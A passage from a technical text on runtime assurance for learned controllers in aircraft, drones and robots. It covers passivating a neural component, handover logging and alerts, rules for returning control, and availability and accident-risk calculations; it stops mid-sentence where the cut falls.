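Powering off the learned component suits one-shot passivation, provided the system first saves the data needed to investigate the fault. It is unsuitable if the fallback shares the component's computer or power supply.

In one stage of an earlier F-15 project, NASA ran a neural network on live flight data but sent its outputs only to the instrumentation, according to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs. Running a learned component this way after it has been disconnected lets engineers check whether the fault persists, and the results may later count as evidence for reconnecting it.

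A component that keeps running after it is disconnected can make wrong estimates of the vehicle's motion. Suppose a learned autopilot uses its last ten seconds of commands to estimate how the aircraft will move. After passivation, its commands no longer affect the aircraft, so the estimate is wrong. The designer can avoid this by feeding the component the commands that the fallback actually sends. Resetting the component also clears the old commands, but the autopilot then needs ten seconds to collect new ones.

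Components that learn in operation have a more serious problem. For a single weight *W*, the NF-15B's learning rule has the form

d*W*/d*t* = −*G*(*ZB* + *L*|*Z*|*W*).

*Z* is a learning signal based on the aircraft's tracking error, *B* is a combination of the network's inputs, *G* sets how fast the network learns, and *L* restrains the growth of the weight *W*. Normally, a change in *W* alters the aircraft's motion, which reduces *Z*, but *W* has no effect on *Z* while the output is blocked. If *Z* and *B* then stay constant and positive, *W* drifts towards −*B*/*L*, whether or not that value helps fly the aircraft.

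The component should therefore stop learning from the effects of its own commands when it is no longer in control. On the NF-15B, Larson and colleagues stopped learning earlier, as soon as the floating limiter began to restrict the network's command.

Freezing the weights preserves everything the network has learned, including anything harmful it learned just before the trigger, while resetting them also discards useful learning. In one formation test, Bomben and colleagues found that handling improved significantly after the network had adapted for about 30 seconds. Saving the weights at intervals would let engineers restore a version from before the fault.

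### Telling the operator

The operator needs to know at once who or what has control. The US rule requires the cockpit to show the current mode, including any transition or reversion, and the position of a selector switch does not count as an indication. A switch may still be set to "autopilot" after the autopilot has disconnected. Each pilot must also get a visual and auditory warning when the autopilot disengages, and this warning must be distinct from all other cockpit warnings.

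The crew may also need an alert before the handover. The FAA (2013) recommends alerting them to conditions that could make manual control unusually difficult after disengagement, such as the aircraft being significantly out of trim. Without the alert, a pilot may have to hold a strong force on the controls immediately after taking over.

EASA also wants the system to explain what failed, why, and how the failure affects the service, and to suggest a workaround. Much of this can wait until the aircraft is stable. The first message should report that the learned component is off, what has replaced it and whether the operator has to act. After one-shot passivation, it should also report that the component will stay off for the rest of the mission.

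### How a handover goes wrong

Handover faults can be brief, so engineers often need logs to find them. Brat and Pai recommend recording monitor data for analysis after operations. The NF-15B's log recorded the time of each mode change, the old and new modes and, in some entries, the reason. A control-room display also showed any exceeded limit in red until the pilot cycled the mode switch, so a momentary violation stayed visible.

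| Fault | Possible cause | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Learned output leaks through | The switch blocks one route but misses another | Actuator commands or the fallback's targets still follow the learned component after the switch |
| Fallback starts from old data | An input has stopped updating, or the fallback has kept an outdated internal state | Input timestamps are too old, or the fallback's first command fits an earlier state of the vehicle |
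| Two sources contend | Both controllers can reach an actuator, or a pilot overrides an autopilot that is still engaged | Commands alternate between two values, or the pilot's inputs and the trim move in opposite directions |
| Operator is unaware of the change | The alert is missing, unclear or lost among others | No alert or acknowledgement appears, or the operator keeps giving instructions to the passivated component |

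Conflict between a pilot and an autopilot is an old problem. An FAA notice in the Federal Register (1999) lists interactions between the two that create hazardous out-of-trim conditions. For example, if a pilot pushes the nose down while the autopilot trims it up, the aircraft may pitch up sharply when the pilot lets go.

Detecting these faults requires a log of both controllers' commands, the monitor's selection, the command that reached the actuators, and the operator's alerts and inputs, all on a common clock. A log that records only the selection will show a normal handover even if the learned component's output is still reaching the actuators. Recording must also continue after the switch. The NF-15B saved its network data only while the network was engaged, so that file could not show what the network computed after it was disengaged.

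## Deciding whether the learned component may return

After a handover to the fallback, sensors can often show within seconds that the vehicle is safe again, but they rarely show what was wrong with the learned component. The designer therefore has to decide before the first mission whether the component may take control again and, if so, what evidence the monitor must have first.

### Four return policies

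The oldest policy is not to return to the learned component. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu et al., 2019) explains that the original Simplex design disabled a controller that had issued an unrecoverable command until someone re-enabled it by hand. This policy makes most sense when the fallback can finish the mission, as a conventional autopilot can on the way to an airport. The aircraft can then do without the component, which has just issued a dangerous command and which nobody on board can inspect. The designer also doesn't have to verify a transition from the fallback to the learned component.

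A second policy is to let a human order the switch back to the learned component. A pilot who felt a gust, or a remote operator who can see that rain has cleared from the camera lens, has information that the monitor may lack. This works best when the vehicle can wait under the fallback, for example by hovering. But a person can't inspect a network's weights any better than a monitor can, and an operator with deliveries to finish has a motive to order the switch too soon. The monitor should therefore reject the order unless the vehicle is in a state that permits the switch.

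Automatic return suits vehicles with no operator available to approve the switch, especially if brief disturbances cause most of the triggers and the fallback is weak. Staying on the fallback can then be more dangerous than returning to the learned component. The drone 12 kilometres from base with 20 minutes of battery left could not get home at its fallback's 8 metres per second. If a gust caused the trigger, the monitor's safest action is probably to return control to the faster learned component. Phan and colleagues add that a fallback which hands control back can be simpler, because it doesn't have to complete the mission efficiently.

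Allowing return also limits the effect of nuisance triggers. On Jäger and colleagues' real robot, the navigation software replanned the path with a sudden jump in curvature, which made the monitor switch to the fallback for a single control period. Without return, the robot would have stayed on the fallback for the rest of the run.

The last policy is automatic return with a limit on the number of interventions. The monitor returns control to the learned component after the first few interventions, but keeps the fallback running once the limit is reached. This policy addresses the caution in ASTM's 2017 edition that repeated interventions may indicate "improper Complex Function performance". The edition doesn't specify a limit, so the designer has to work one out.

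### The cause of the trigger

Whether it makes sense to return control to the learned component depends mainly on why the monitor triggered. Suppose a drone under a learned autopilot gets too close to its geofence. A gust may have pushed it there while the autopilot was already correcting. The drone may be over a frozen lake, whose surface the network misreads, and will fly well again once it is past the lake. Or a memory fault may have corrupted the network's weights, so that it steers towards the fence every time. The drone's position and speed at the trigger could be identical in all three cases.

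| Cause | Evidence during operation | Policy it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Passing disturbance, such as a gust | Independent sensors recorded the disturbance, and the component's blocked commands are sensible | Automatic return |
| Inputs that the component handles badly | Blocked commands go wrong in the same place, light or weather, but are sensible elsewhere | Automatic return outside those conditions, if the monitor can recognise them |
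| Persistent fault in the component or its sensors | Blocked commands stay wrong as conditions change, or a new trigger soon follows each return | No return before maintenance |

Most of this evidence requires the component to keep running with its output blocked. The monitor can then check whether each blocked command would have triggered the fallback again. It has far more time for this check than it had for the original decision to switch, because the fallback is keeping the vehicle safe.

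A replay test can reveal some persistent faults. Before the flight, engineers store a set of inputs together with the network's outputs. After passivation, the system runs the same inputs through the network again. If the network's calculations are exactly repeatable, any difference in the outputs points to corrupted memory or a failing processor. Matching outputs don't show that the network is sound, though, because badly learned weights will produce the same wrong outputs in both runs.

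Camera faults need a different check. Ferreira and colleagues list defects, such as shifted pixels and random noise, that engineers have specific methods to detect. A stuck pixel, for instance, stays in the same part of the image while the scene changes. Unfamiliar versions of familiar objects are harder to diagnose because the camera is working properly. Ferreira and colleagues also warn that a monitor may detect errors from one cause better than those from another, so developers should test the diagnosis separately for each cause.

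If it is unclear whether the fault is persistent, the designer should assume it is, unless the fallback cannot safely finish the mission. Switching the learned component back on by mistake exposes the vehicle to the same fault again, while leaving it off unnecessarily usually only reduces performance.

### Why return needs a stricter condition than the trigger

The simplest return rule gives control back to the learned component as soon as the trigger condition clears. In the geofence example, this fails if the threshold depends on speed. The drone brakes and stops about 3 metres from the fence. That is also about the trigger threshold for a drone at rest, which is the allowance for position error. Small changes in the measured position can then switch control back and forth, and each switch can make the commands jump. If the learned component is still steering for the fence, it will move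 the drone a little closer whenever it has control.

Engineers prevent rapid switching back and forth with *hysteresis*, using separate thresholds for switching to the fallback and for returning to the learned component. The return threshold lies further inside the safe region, so the vehicle has to move some distance before it can trigger the fallback again.

Take the fixed trigger of 46.5 metres, and suppose the designer wants at least 5 seconds between a return and the next trigger. In the worst case, the learned component flies straight at the fence at 15 metres per second, the most that the speed limiter allows. It covers 75 metres in 5 seconds, so the drone must be at least

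46.5 + 75 = 121.5 metres

from the fence before the monitor gives control back. This assumes that the position error stays the same. If the error can change from 3 metres in one direction to 3 metres in the other, the designer has to add another 6 metres.

A fallback that only stops the drone cannot meet this condition. It leaves the drone hovering near the fence until the battery runs low or someone intervenes. For the learned component to return automatically, the fallback must also fly the drone inwards. At 5 metres per second, flying from 3 metres to 121.5 metres from the fence takes about 24 seconds. Even this fallback cannot meet the condition in a corridor less than 243 metres wide, because no point in it is far enough from both sides.

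The designer can relax the condition by taking speed into account. Suppose the drone is at rest and an assured limiter outside the learned component restricts acceleration to 2 metres per second squared. In 5 seconds, the drone can cover 25 metres and reach 10 metres per second. At that speed, and with the same delays, the trigger threshold is about 26.6 metres. The drone can therefore switch back to the learned component at 51.6 metres if both thresholds depend on speed, but it still needs a fallback that can fly it there.

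Phan and colleagues use a condition of the same form for a simulated rover that must avoid obstacles. When the rover is moving at its full speed of 0.8 metres per second, the monitor switches to the fallback if the nearest obstacle is closer than 0.41 metres. It returns control to the learned component only if that distance is at least 0.81 metres. The rover covers the extra 0.4 metres in five control steps of a tenth of a second, so the margin rules out another switch to the fallback in the next four steps. The fallback brakes to a stop, picks a random safe direction, turns and drives off, so it can reach a state that permits return.

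### Minimum dwell times

Designers can also prevent chattering with a *minimum dwell time*, a rule that a controller must stay in control for a set period once selected. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) derives such a period for a system that chooses among several controllers. Suppose that *t* steps after a switch, the controller has reduced an initial deviation to at most *κρ*ᵗ times its size, where *κ* allows for temporary growth and *ρ* is less than 1. The deviation cannot build up over many switches if the dwell time *τ* satisfies

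*τ* > log *κ* / log(1/*ρ*).

For example, if *κ* is 4 and *ρ* is 0.9, each controller must keep control for at least 14 steps.

A safety wrapper can impose this rule only on the fallback. The formula assumes that every controller stabilises the system, which nobody has proved for the learned component, and the monitor must be free to take control from that component at any moment. The component's minimum time in control therefore has to come from the gap between the thresholds, such as the 75 metres in the geofence example. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves more generally that a sufficiently wide hysteresis band guarantees a minimum time between switches. The band can also vary with the system's state, which avoids unnecessary switching in some regions.

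A minimum time in the fallback is still useful because it lets a gust pass and gives the monitor time to examine the component. It doesn't replace the return threshold, however, because a drone that hovers 3 metres from the fence for 10 seconds is still as close to its next trigger as when it stopped.

Jäger and colleagues consider fixed dwell times too conservative. Their robot instead returns control to the learned component once it enters the small ellipse of states identified in the first stage of their proof. They also added an adjustable margin inside the ellipse, but in simulation they found no systematic difference between requiring the robot to reach 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the ellipse's limit (measured by the function that defines the ellipse). They attribute this to the ellipse already lying well inside the region where the fallback can recover the robot, so that the two thresholds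 are far apart anyway. They justify the lack of a dwell time with a stability proof for the fallback. That proof does not cover an unverified network, so safety after a return still depends on the trigger.

The condition takes longer to meet on sharp bends. With the monitor looking 15 steps ahead and the faster fallback in use, interventions on the real robot averaged 2 seconds on the gentlest curve and 12.7 seconds on the sharpest. The robot then drove an urban test track three times with a neural network as its main controller. Excluding triggers at the start and end of the track, there was about one intervention per run. The longest lasted 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. Three runs are too few to establish a failure rate, but they demonstrate switching in both directions with a neural network on a physical robot.

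*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of wrappers that rely on a fallback, describes a much more lenient rule. A method called gatekeeper calculates the longest time the learned component could keep running before the system switches to the fallback, with the whole path still certified as safe. It lets the component act whenever this time is greater than zero. This is safe if the calculation is right, but the component may return for only a fraction of a second. A designer could use the same calculation with two thresholds, switching to the fallback when the time falls to zero and letting the component return only when it is at least 5 seconds.

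### How SOTER switches in both directions

SOTER is a programming framework for robots, published in 2019, that includes return in the design of the wrapper. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, in *SOTER*, objected that existing techniques had no principled way to give control back. In their framework, a programmer supplies the learned component, the fallback, a *safe region* that the system must never leave and a smaller *safer region* inside it. Software then generates the monitor, which runs once every checking interval, Δ:

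- While the learned component has control, the monitor calculates whether any possible commands could take the system out of the safe region within 2Δ. If they could, it switches to the fallback.
- While the fallback has control, the monitor checks whether the system is in the safer region. If it is, the monitor switches back.

The monitor looks two checking intervals (2Δ) ahead to allow for the worst case. Danger may arise just after a check, so up to Δ can pass before the next one, and the fallback may then need up to another Δ to issue its first command. If Δ is 0.1 seconds, a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 3 metres in those two intervals.

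For the guarantee to hold, the regions and the fallback must meet three conditions:

- The fallback can keep the system in the safe region indefinitely.
- From anywhere in the safe region, the fallback eventually brings the system into the safer region and keeps it there for at least Δ, so that a check will find it there.
- From the safer region, no commands can take the system out of the safe region within 2Δ.

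The requirement that the fallback reach the safer region guarantees that the learned component will get control back. A drone whose fallback only brakes would not meet this requirement. It would still be safe, because Desai and colleagues' proof of safety doesn't depend on the requirement, but its learned component might never regain control. The proof treats the learned component as a black box and uses only the range of commands it can issue.

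The last condition prevents an immediate switch back, but it guarantees the component control for only one checking interval. Desai and colleagues note that a short interval and a large safer region let the component run more but may cause more switching. They leave the choice to the programmer. For their drone's flight controls, they made the safer region as large as the last condition allows. By their definitions, the drone then enters the safer region exactly where the trigger condition clears, so there is no extra hysteresis.

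A second wrapper, which protects the drone from running out of battery, has widely separated thresholds. Its monitor triggers a landing when the charge might soon be too low to land safely, and lets the learned component return only when the charge is above 85 per cent. A drone that has landed with a low battery can reach that level only by recharging, so the wrapper works more like one-shot passivation than automatic return.

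In one test, a drone flew a course between four points. The unprotected controller took 10 seconds on average but could collide with obstacles. SOTER, which can switch in both directions, took 14 seconds, and the fallback alone took 24. Two-way switching therefore avoided most of the delay that the fallback alone would have caused.

In a longer simulation, the drone flew to random points in a city for 104 hours, covering about 1,500 kilometres. The high-performance controllers were in control more than 96 per cent of the time. Fallbacks took control and averted a possible failure 109 times. But the drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In every crash, the monitor had switched correctly, but the computer had not run the fallback in time. The proof assumes that the fallback runs within each interval, which the team's operating system did not guarantee. Desai and colleagues believe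 that a real-time operating system would prevent such crashes, but the experiment did not test one.

They also left open how several wrappers should coordinate their switching. For example, if the wrapper around a route planner switches to its fallback, it may need the flight controls to be in fallback too. If the flight controls' wrapper then returned control to its learned component, it could remove a condition that the route planner's fallback depends on.

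### Retraining the network while the fallback is in control

SOTER returns control to the same component that caused the trigger. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture tries to improve the component first. The command that caused the trigger goes into a pool of training examples with a large penalty, although the system never carried it out. While the fallback is in control, the following happens in each time step:

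1. The network computes the command that it would give, with its output blocked.
2. Software simulates the system for one step under that command.
3. The software gives the command a large penalty if it would have caused a trigger, and otherwise a score for performance.
4. The result joins the pool, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the pool to update the network.

The monitor can return control to the network based on distance, as it does for the rover. It can also simulate the retrained network in control for a number of steps and return control only if no trigger occurs. Unlike SOTER's check, this simulation accounts for the network's own behaviour. Phan and colleagues say SOTER's check is more conservative because it has to allow for any command.

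The rover's network first trained for 5 million steps in a simulated field of 12 fixed obstacles. The full architecture then ran from 10,000 random starting points. The monitor triggered in 456 of these runs, and the fallback was in control for 70,974 steps, each producing one update to the network. To measure the effect, four versions of the network were tested without the wrapper, each from the same 1,000 starting points.

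| Updates during operation | Runs that met the trigger condition | Runs that reached the target | Runs that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 865 | 35 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 | 49 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 | 50 |
| About 71,000 | 8 | 970 | 22 |

Another 3 million steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates. Retraining concentrates on situations the rover encounters, including those where it gets into trouble.

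The result gives only limited support for returning control after a single intervention. Phan and colleagues say that the monitor can return control "with high confidence" that the network will not repeat its mistakes. But the average run with a trigger produced only about 156 updates, and it took 20,000 updates, or about 128 such runs, to reduce the number of triggers by a fifth. Retraining clearly improves the network over many missions, but within any one mission, safe return depends mostly on the return condition. The obstacles were also the same in training and testing.

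The team's other main experiment used a simulated artificial pancreas, which controls a diabetic patient's blood sugar by delivering insulin. Its fallback turns off the insulin pump. The monitor triggered in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test, the original network reached an unrecoverable state from all 1,000 starting points, and the retrained network from none. The team deliberately undertrained the original network, so the experiment shows that a network can finish its training during operation. It provides less evidence that a fault in a fully trained network can be repaired this way.

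The training data also affects whether the network stops issuing unrecoverable commands. In a test with an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some networks by replacing each unrecoverable command with the fallback's command. These networks issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalised for their own unrecoverable commands issued none. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) recommends learning from the fallback's commands while the fallback is in control, because this requires no simulation. This is compatible with the pendulum result because the later design also adds the penalised command to the training pool, whereas the pendulum networks that failed had only acceptable commands to learn from.

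### Recent designs with two-way switching

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) describes a network that learns on a real robot, within a region whose limits are a fixed fraction of the safety limits. If the robot may tilt by up to 20 degrees and the fraction is 0.7, the monitor switches to the fallback at 14 degrees. The fallback then has a set number of steps to bring the robot back inside the region, after which the network regains control. The network learns from the fallback's commands as well as its own experience. The closer the robot is to its safety limits, the more of each training batch comes from the fallback.

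Cai, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments*, applied a similar design to a simulated four-legged robot. Their fallback aims for a point well inside the region instead of its edge. If a tilt of 14 degrees triggers the fallback and the target is 30 per cent of that, the fallback aims for 4.2 degrees. This separates the trigger point from the return point without a second threshold. The fallback also updates its model of the robot from the latest sensor data at each trigger, because a fixed fallback designed for dry ground may fail on ice. If the fallback cannot bring the robot back inside the region, it keeps control, and the network gets no further practice.

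Retraining in operation is harder to justify on a civil aircraft. Level C evidence gathered for one set of weights does not cover the weights produced by an update in flight. Wang and colleagues warn that errors in observations or feedback can persist through updates to a model. A faulty sensor could therefore cause a trigger and then corrupt the retraining meant to correct it. A developer can avoid both problems by recording the data in flight and retraining on the ground.

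### Whether a safe state is enough

The same objection applies to all these return conditions based on the system's state. If the fallback flew a drone to 121.5 metres from the fence, the drone's position does not show whether the learned component works again.

The argument for letting the component return is that the wrapper's safety never depended on the component working. The braking proof holds for any command, and SOTER's holds for any command within the component's range. Zheng and colleagues similarly describe the learned controller's authority over the physical system as always conditional on the runtime assurance mechanism. If it was safe to give an unverified component control at take-off, it should be equally safe to do so again from a state that permits return.

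But as with assurance credit, the quality of the component matters when the wrapper is imperfect. Suppose the wrapper fails once in 10,000 interventions and a healthy component needs one intervention every 10 hours. The wrapper then fails about once in 100,000 hours. If a persistent fault makes the component trigger an intervention every 30 seconds, or 120 times an hour, the wrapper's chance of failing in each hour rises to about 1.2 per cent. That is 1,200 times higher, even though each return met the same condition. SOTER's 34 simulated crashes show that a wrapper with a proof can still fail often when one of its assumptions doesn't hold.

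The reply also assumes that the monitor covers every hazard. A corrupted network that steers a drone towards a geofence may also have stopped recognising power lines. If the monitor checks only the geofence, its trigger may be the only warning of the power-line hazard, which remains after the drone has flown away from the fence.

The monitor therefore needs evidence about the component as well as the state, particularly if the coverage has gaps. Checking the component's blocked commands for a while before it returns provides some evidence, as does simulating the network in control, which Phan and colleagues do. Simulation is most convincing when the network's inputs are a few numbers, such as speed and distance. It is less convincing for a network that flies using camera images, because the simulated images may leave out whatever caused the mistake.

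Stronger evidence is possible for simple learned controllers. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) describes a method that uses a learned controller only if a test guarantees that the controller will stabilise the system, and otherwise uses the fallback. But the method relies on linear dynamics, and no comparable guarantee exists for a large vision network.

Another option is to test the component without its fallback. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024), a real four-legged robot learned over 20 episodes of 15 seconds each. The researchers switched off the fallback in the last episode to check whether the network had learned to be safe. This is a reasonable laboratory test, but 15 seconds of safe walking cannot rule out a rare fault, and nobody could run such a test on an aircraft in service.

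### Limiting repeated interventions

A limit on interventions deals with both weaknesses in the reply. If the monitor allows at most three interventions per mission, the wrapper in the example above has at most about a 3 in 10,000 chance of failing during the mission, however faulty the component is. Repeated triggers are also evidence that the component is faulty, and a designer can estimate how strong that evidence is.

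In this invented example, one flight in 1,000 starts with a persistent fault in the learned component. A healthy component triggers the fallback 0.1 times an hour on average, and a faulty one 5 times. If triggers occur independently, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the component is faulty, given the number of triggers in the first hour.

| Interventions in the first hour | Probability of a persistent fault |
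|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 4 | 98% |

A single intervention is hardly evidence of a fault, because a component this faulty would normally have caused more. By the third, a fault is about as likely as not, so three is a sensible limit. A healthy component would reach it in only about one in 6,500 one-hour flights. Two interventions within the first ten minutes make the probability of a fault about 53 per cent, so the monitor should also have a lower limit for short periods.

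Triggers are not independent, because several can have the same cause. On a gusty day, a healthy component may trigger the monitor several times in ten minutes. The monitor could count triggers from the same gust as one if an independent sensor recorded the gust. But the wrapper could fail during any intervention, whatever the cause, so the designer should also set a higher limit on the total number of interventions.

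The count belongs in the monitor, where restarting the learned component cannot reset it. If several monitors protect the same component, they need a shared count. Otherwise, a faulty component could trigger each of them twice without reaching a limit of three.

The designer also has to plan for the drone reaching its intervention limit at the worst possible place. If the third intervention occurs 12 kilometres from base, the drone with the slow fallback will run out of battery on the way home. It should turn back after the second intervention, while the learned component can still fly it, or stay close enough to a landing site for the fallback to reach it.

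## Calculating what one-shot passivation costs in availability

One-shot passivation is an intervention limit that allows no returns to the learned component. It reduces the learned component's availability by an amount that depends mainly on how often the monitor triggers and how long the mission lasts, and two short formulas give an estimate. This loss also affects safety, because an aircraft that loses its learned component early spends the rest of the flight on its fallback.

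### Two formulas for availability

Suppose the monitor triggers *L* times per hour on average while the learned component has control, on a mission of *T* hours. If triggers come independently and at a constant rate, the probability that none has occurred by time *t* is exp(−*Lt*). Under one-shot passivation, the component is still in control at time *t* only if there has been no trigger, so its average time in control is

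∫₀ᵀ exp(−*Lt*) d*t* = (1 − exp(−*LT*))/*L*.

Dividing by the length of the mission gives the availability:

*A*(one-shot) = (1 − exp(−*LT*))/(*LT*).

When *LT* is small, this is close to 1 − *LT*/2. A rare trigger is equally likely at any point in the flight, so when it occurs, the component is off for half the flight on average.

If the component may return, the mission becomes a series of cycles. The component has control for 1/*L* hours on average, and the fallback then has control for *r* hours on average. The component's share of each cycle is

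*A*(return) = (1/*L*)/(1/*L* + *r*) = 1/(1 + *Lr*).

This long-run average does not depend on the length of the mission. A short mission has slightly higher availability because it starts with the component in control.

Both formulas assume that the trigger rate is constant and that triggers are independent of one another. They also assume that the fallback continues the mission without lengthening it. If the fallback is a parachute, a trigger ends the whole mission, not just the component's part in it.

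### A two-hour flight

The figures in this example are invented. A monitor makes ten checks a second, and each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. With 36,000 checks an hour, *L* is 0.36 per hour, or one nuisance trigger about every 2.8 hours. On a two-hour flight, *LT* is 0.72. If the policy allows the system to return to the machine-learning component, it does so after 30 seconds.

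| Policy | Flights that lose the component for good | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot passivation | 51% | 71% |
| One return allowed | 16% | 94% |
| Two returns allowed | 3.7% | 99% |
| Unlimited return | None | 99.7% |

For the two middle rows, let *P*ₖ be the probability of at least *k* triggers during the flight. With two returns allowed, the component regains control after each of the first two triggers and stays off after the third, so its average time in control is (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₃)/*L*, minus a few seconds on the fallback. The first two returns provide most of the benefit of unlimited return.

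Availability averages 71 per cent but varies widely between flights. Just under half of the flights keep the component throughout, and the others lose it for an average of 67 minutes. An airline or a drone operator would have to plan for losing the component on any flight.

One-shot passivation reduces availability more on longer flights. On a half-hour flight, it switches the component off in 16 per cent of cases and leaves 92 per cent availability. On a ten-hour flight, it does so in 97 per cent of cases and leaves 27 per cent, while unlimited return still gives 99.7 per cent. To reach 99 per cent on the two-hour flight, a one-shot design needs a false-alarm chance of about 1 in 3.6 million per check, which is 36 times lower than that of the monitor in the example. With return, availability is still 97 per cent even if the fallback keeps control for five minutes each time instead of 30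 seconds.

### When false alarms come in clusters

Ten checks a second are rarely independent. If glare from a wet runway causes the monitor to make an error on one image, it will probably cause an error on the next.

Suppose that 1 check in 100,000 still gives a false alarm, but that the false alarms come in bursts of 20 that each last two seconds. A burst then occurs about every 56 hours. One-shot passivation switches the component off in only 3.5 per cent of two-hour flights, and availability is 98 per cent. A designer who multiplied the false-alarm chance by the number of checks would overestimate the number of affected flights by a factor of about fourteen.

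False alarms can also cluster by flight. Suppose they all occur on the one flight in ten that heads into a low sun, at a rate of 3.6 per hour. The average rate over all flights is still 0.36 per hour.

| Distribution of false alarms | One-shot availability | Availability with two returns | Flights locked out despite two returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all flights | 71% | 99% | 3.7% |
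| All on one flight in ten | 91% | 94% | 9.7% |

Two returns now help much less, because a flight that has one false alarm will usually have several more. So a designer who knows only the average false-alarm rate can't tell whether allowing a few returns is worthwhile.

Counting affected missions avoids the problem. *AutoIntervene* (2026) does this for a robot that hands control to a human operator when its monitor triggers and takes it back afterwards. Its false-trigger rate is the fraction of uneventful runs with at least one unnecessary handover, which is also the share of missions that one-shot passivation would spoil. Measuring this rate requires no assumption of independence, but it does require many runs. The experiment used ten uneventful runs per method, and even a monitor that never triggered in ten runs could have a true rate as high as 26 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

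### What each policy does to accident risk

Whether one-shot passivation trades availability for safety, as its supporters usually argue, depends on why the learned component went wrong and how safe the fallback is.

An excursion occurs when the component actually heads for the predefined bounds and the wrapper must intervene to prevent an accident. This illustration assumes one excursion per 1,000 hours and a wrapper that fails in one excursion out of 10,000, and it ignores nuisance triggers for now. If the component can be switched back on any number of times, the probability of an accident on a two-hour flight is 2.000 × 10⁻⁷. One-shot passivation lowers it to 1.998 × 10⁻⁷, a 0.1% reduction. The benefit is small because passivation prevents only second and later excursions, which almost never happen when excursions are rare and independent.

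The result is very different if an excursion can come from a persistent fault. Suppose one in ten first excursions does, and the faulty component then causes another every 30 seconds for as long as it keeps returning. With an average of one hour of flight remaining, it would cause 120 more excursions. That is an average of 12 more per first excursion, so unlimited return raises the accident risk thirteenfold. One-shot passivation prevents all of these further excursions, and a limit of two returns prevents nearly all of them, since a faulty component can then cause at most three excursions in total.

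The third part of the calculation is the risk of flying on the fallback. With the nuisance triggers from the earlier example, a one-shot design spends an average of 34 minutes of each two-hour flight on its fallback, compared with about 22 seconds with unlimited return. Suppose the fallback is safe enough for short recoveries but is worse than the learned component at avoiding bad weather and other aircraft, and has one accident per million hours. The table gives accidents per ten million flights.

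| Policy | Excursions, if none signals a persistent fault | Excursions, if one in ten does | Flying on the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot passivation | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| Two returns allowed | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited return | 2.0 | 26 | 0.1 |

One-shot passivation now has the fewest accidents from excursions, even without persistent faults, but only because nuisance triggers keep the component out of use 29 per cent of the time. With persistent faults, however, its total accident rate is 7.2 per ten million flights, compared with 2.6 for a limit of two returns. Without persistent faults, it is the least safe of the three policies overall.

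With persistent faults at this rate, one-shot passivation does better than the two-return limit only if the fallback has fewer than about one accident in 6 million hours. A conventional autopilot that matches the learned component everywhere might achieve that, but the fallback that was so slow that a drone ran out of battery on its way home would not.

How long a fallback has to last also affects what the designer must build. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) analyses the sensors of a self-driving car that has to handle its own failures. After a sensing fault, the car can either keep driving with reduced abilities or only bring itself to a safe stop. Under the baseline policy, removing sensors one at a time produced 292 additional cases in which the car lacked adequate sensing in some direction. The number fell to 73 when the car only had to stop safely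 after any of the five kinds of sensing fault. These cases are design shortfalls, not accidents, but they suggest how much more a vehicle needs if it has to continue its journey on a fallback. A one-shot design for an aircraft usually has to keep operating on its fallback, because an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop.

### How often current monitors trigger unnecessarily

The false-alarm chance of 1 in 100,000 is far lower than any monitor for learned perception achieved in the experiments below. Ferreira and colleagues describe three measures for judging a monitor by its effect on the whole system: the safety it adds, the hazard that remains, and the availability it takes away.

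Dario and colleagues applied these measures to their three runway monitors, using 2,212 synthetic images of runways that the network had not seen in training. Without a monitor, the network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images.

| Monitors in use | Images with an error that no monitor caught | Images rejected although the network was right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| Abnormal model behaviour only | 16.2% | 6.6% |
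| Unlike the training data only | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Operating conditions only | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The three monitors mostly catch different errors, so together they remove about half of them, but their false alarms also add up. Artificial fog worsened this trade-off. At medium severity, the check for images unlike the training data cut uncaught errors from 26 to 6 per cent, but it also rejected 59 per cent of all images even though the network had read them correctly.

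Even the monitor that triggers least often, on 6.6 per cent of images, would make one-shot passivation useless if it acted on single images. At ten independent images a second, it would produce a nuisance trigger after about a second and a half. The true figure would be different because real landing images are strongly correlated, and a designer would combine many images before passivating the component. Some of the test images were also deliberately outside the operational design domain. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability their monitors allow is too low for safety-critical use.

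Triggering the fallback more often does not necessarily give more protection. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. Without a monitor, the car completed 44 per cent of its missions. With a monitor that checked only the current state, the fallback was triggered 30 times per run and the completion rate stayed at 44 per cent. With a monitor that predicted the consequences of each command, the fallback was triggered about 5 times per run and the rate rose to 73 per cent. The first monitor often acted after the mission had become hard to complete, so its triggers reduced availability without saving many missions.

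### Stopping and resuming in robot experiments

Robot arms are convenient for comparing the two policies because a failed attempt does little damage and researchers can repeat it thousands of times. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied two networks that turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements. They saved the simulation's state at regular points in each run, then restarted from the same point with different responses to see which would have worked best, for a total of 128,340 restarts.

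One response was to stop the attempt, reset the scene and start again. This is the nearest equivalent to one-shot passivation, although the same network gets another attempt. Let *p* be the share of runs that would fail. Stopping is worthwhile only if the share of good runs that it interrupts stays below

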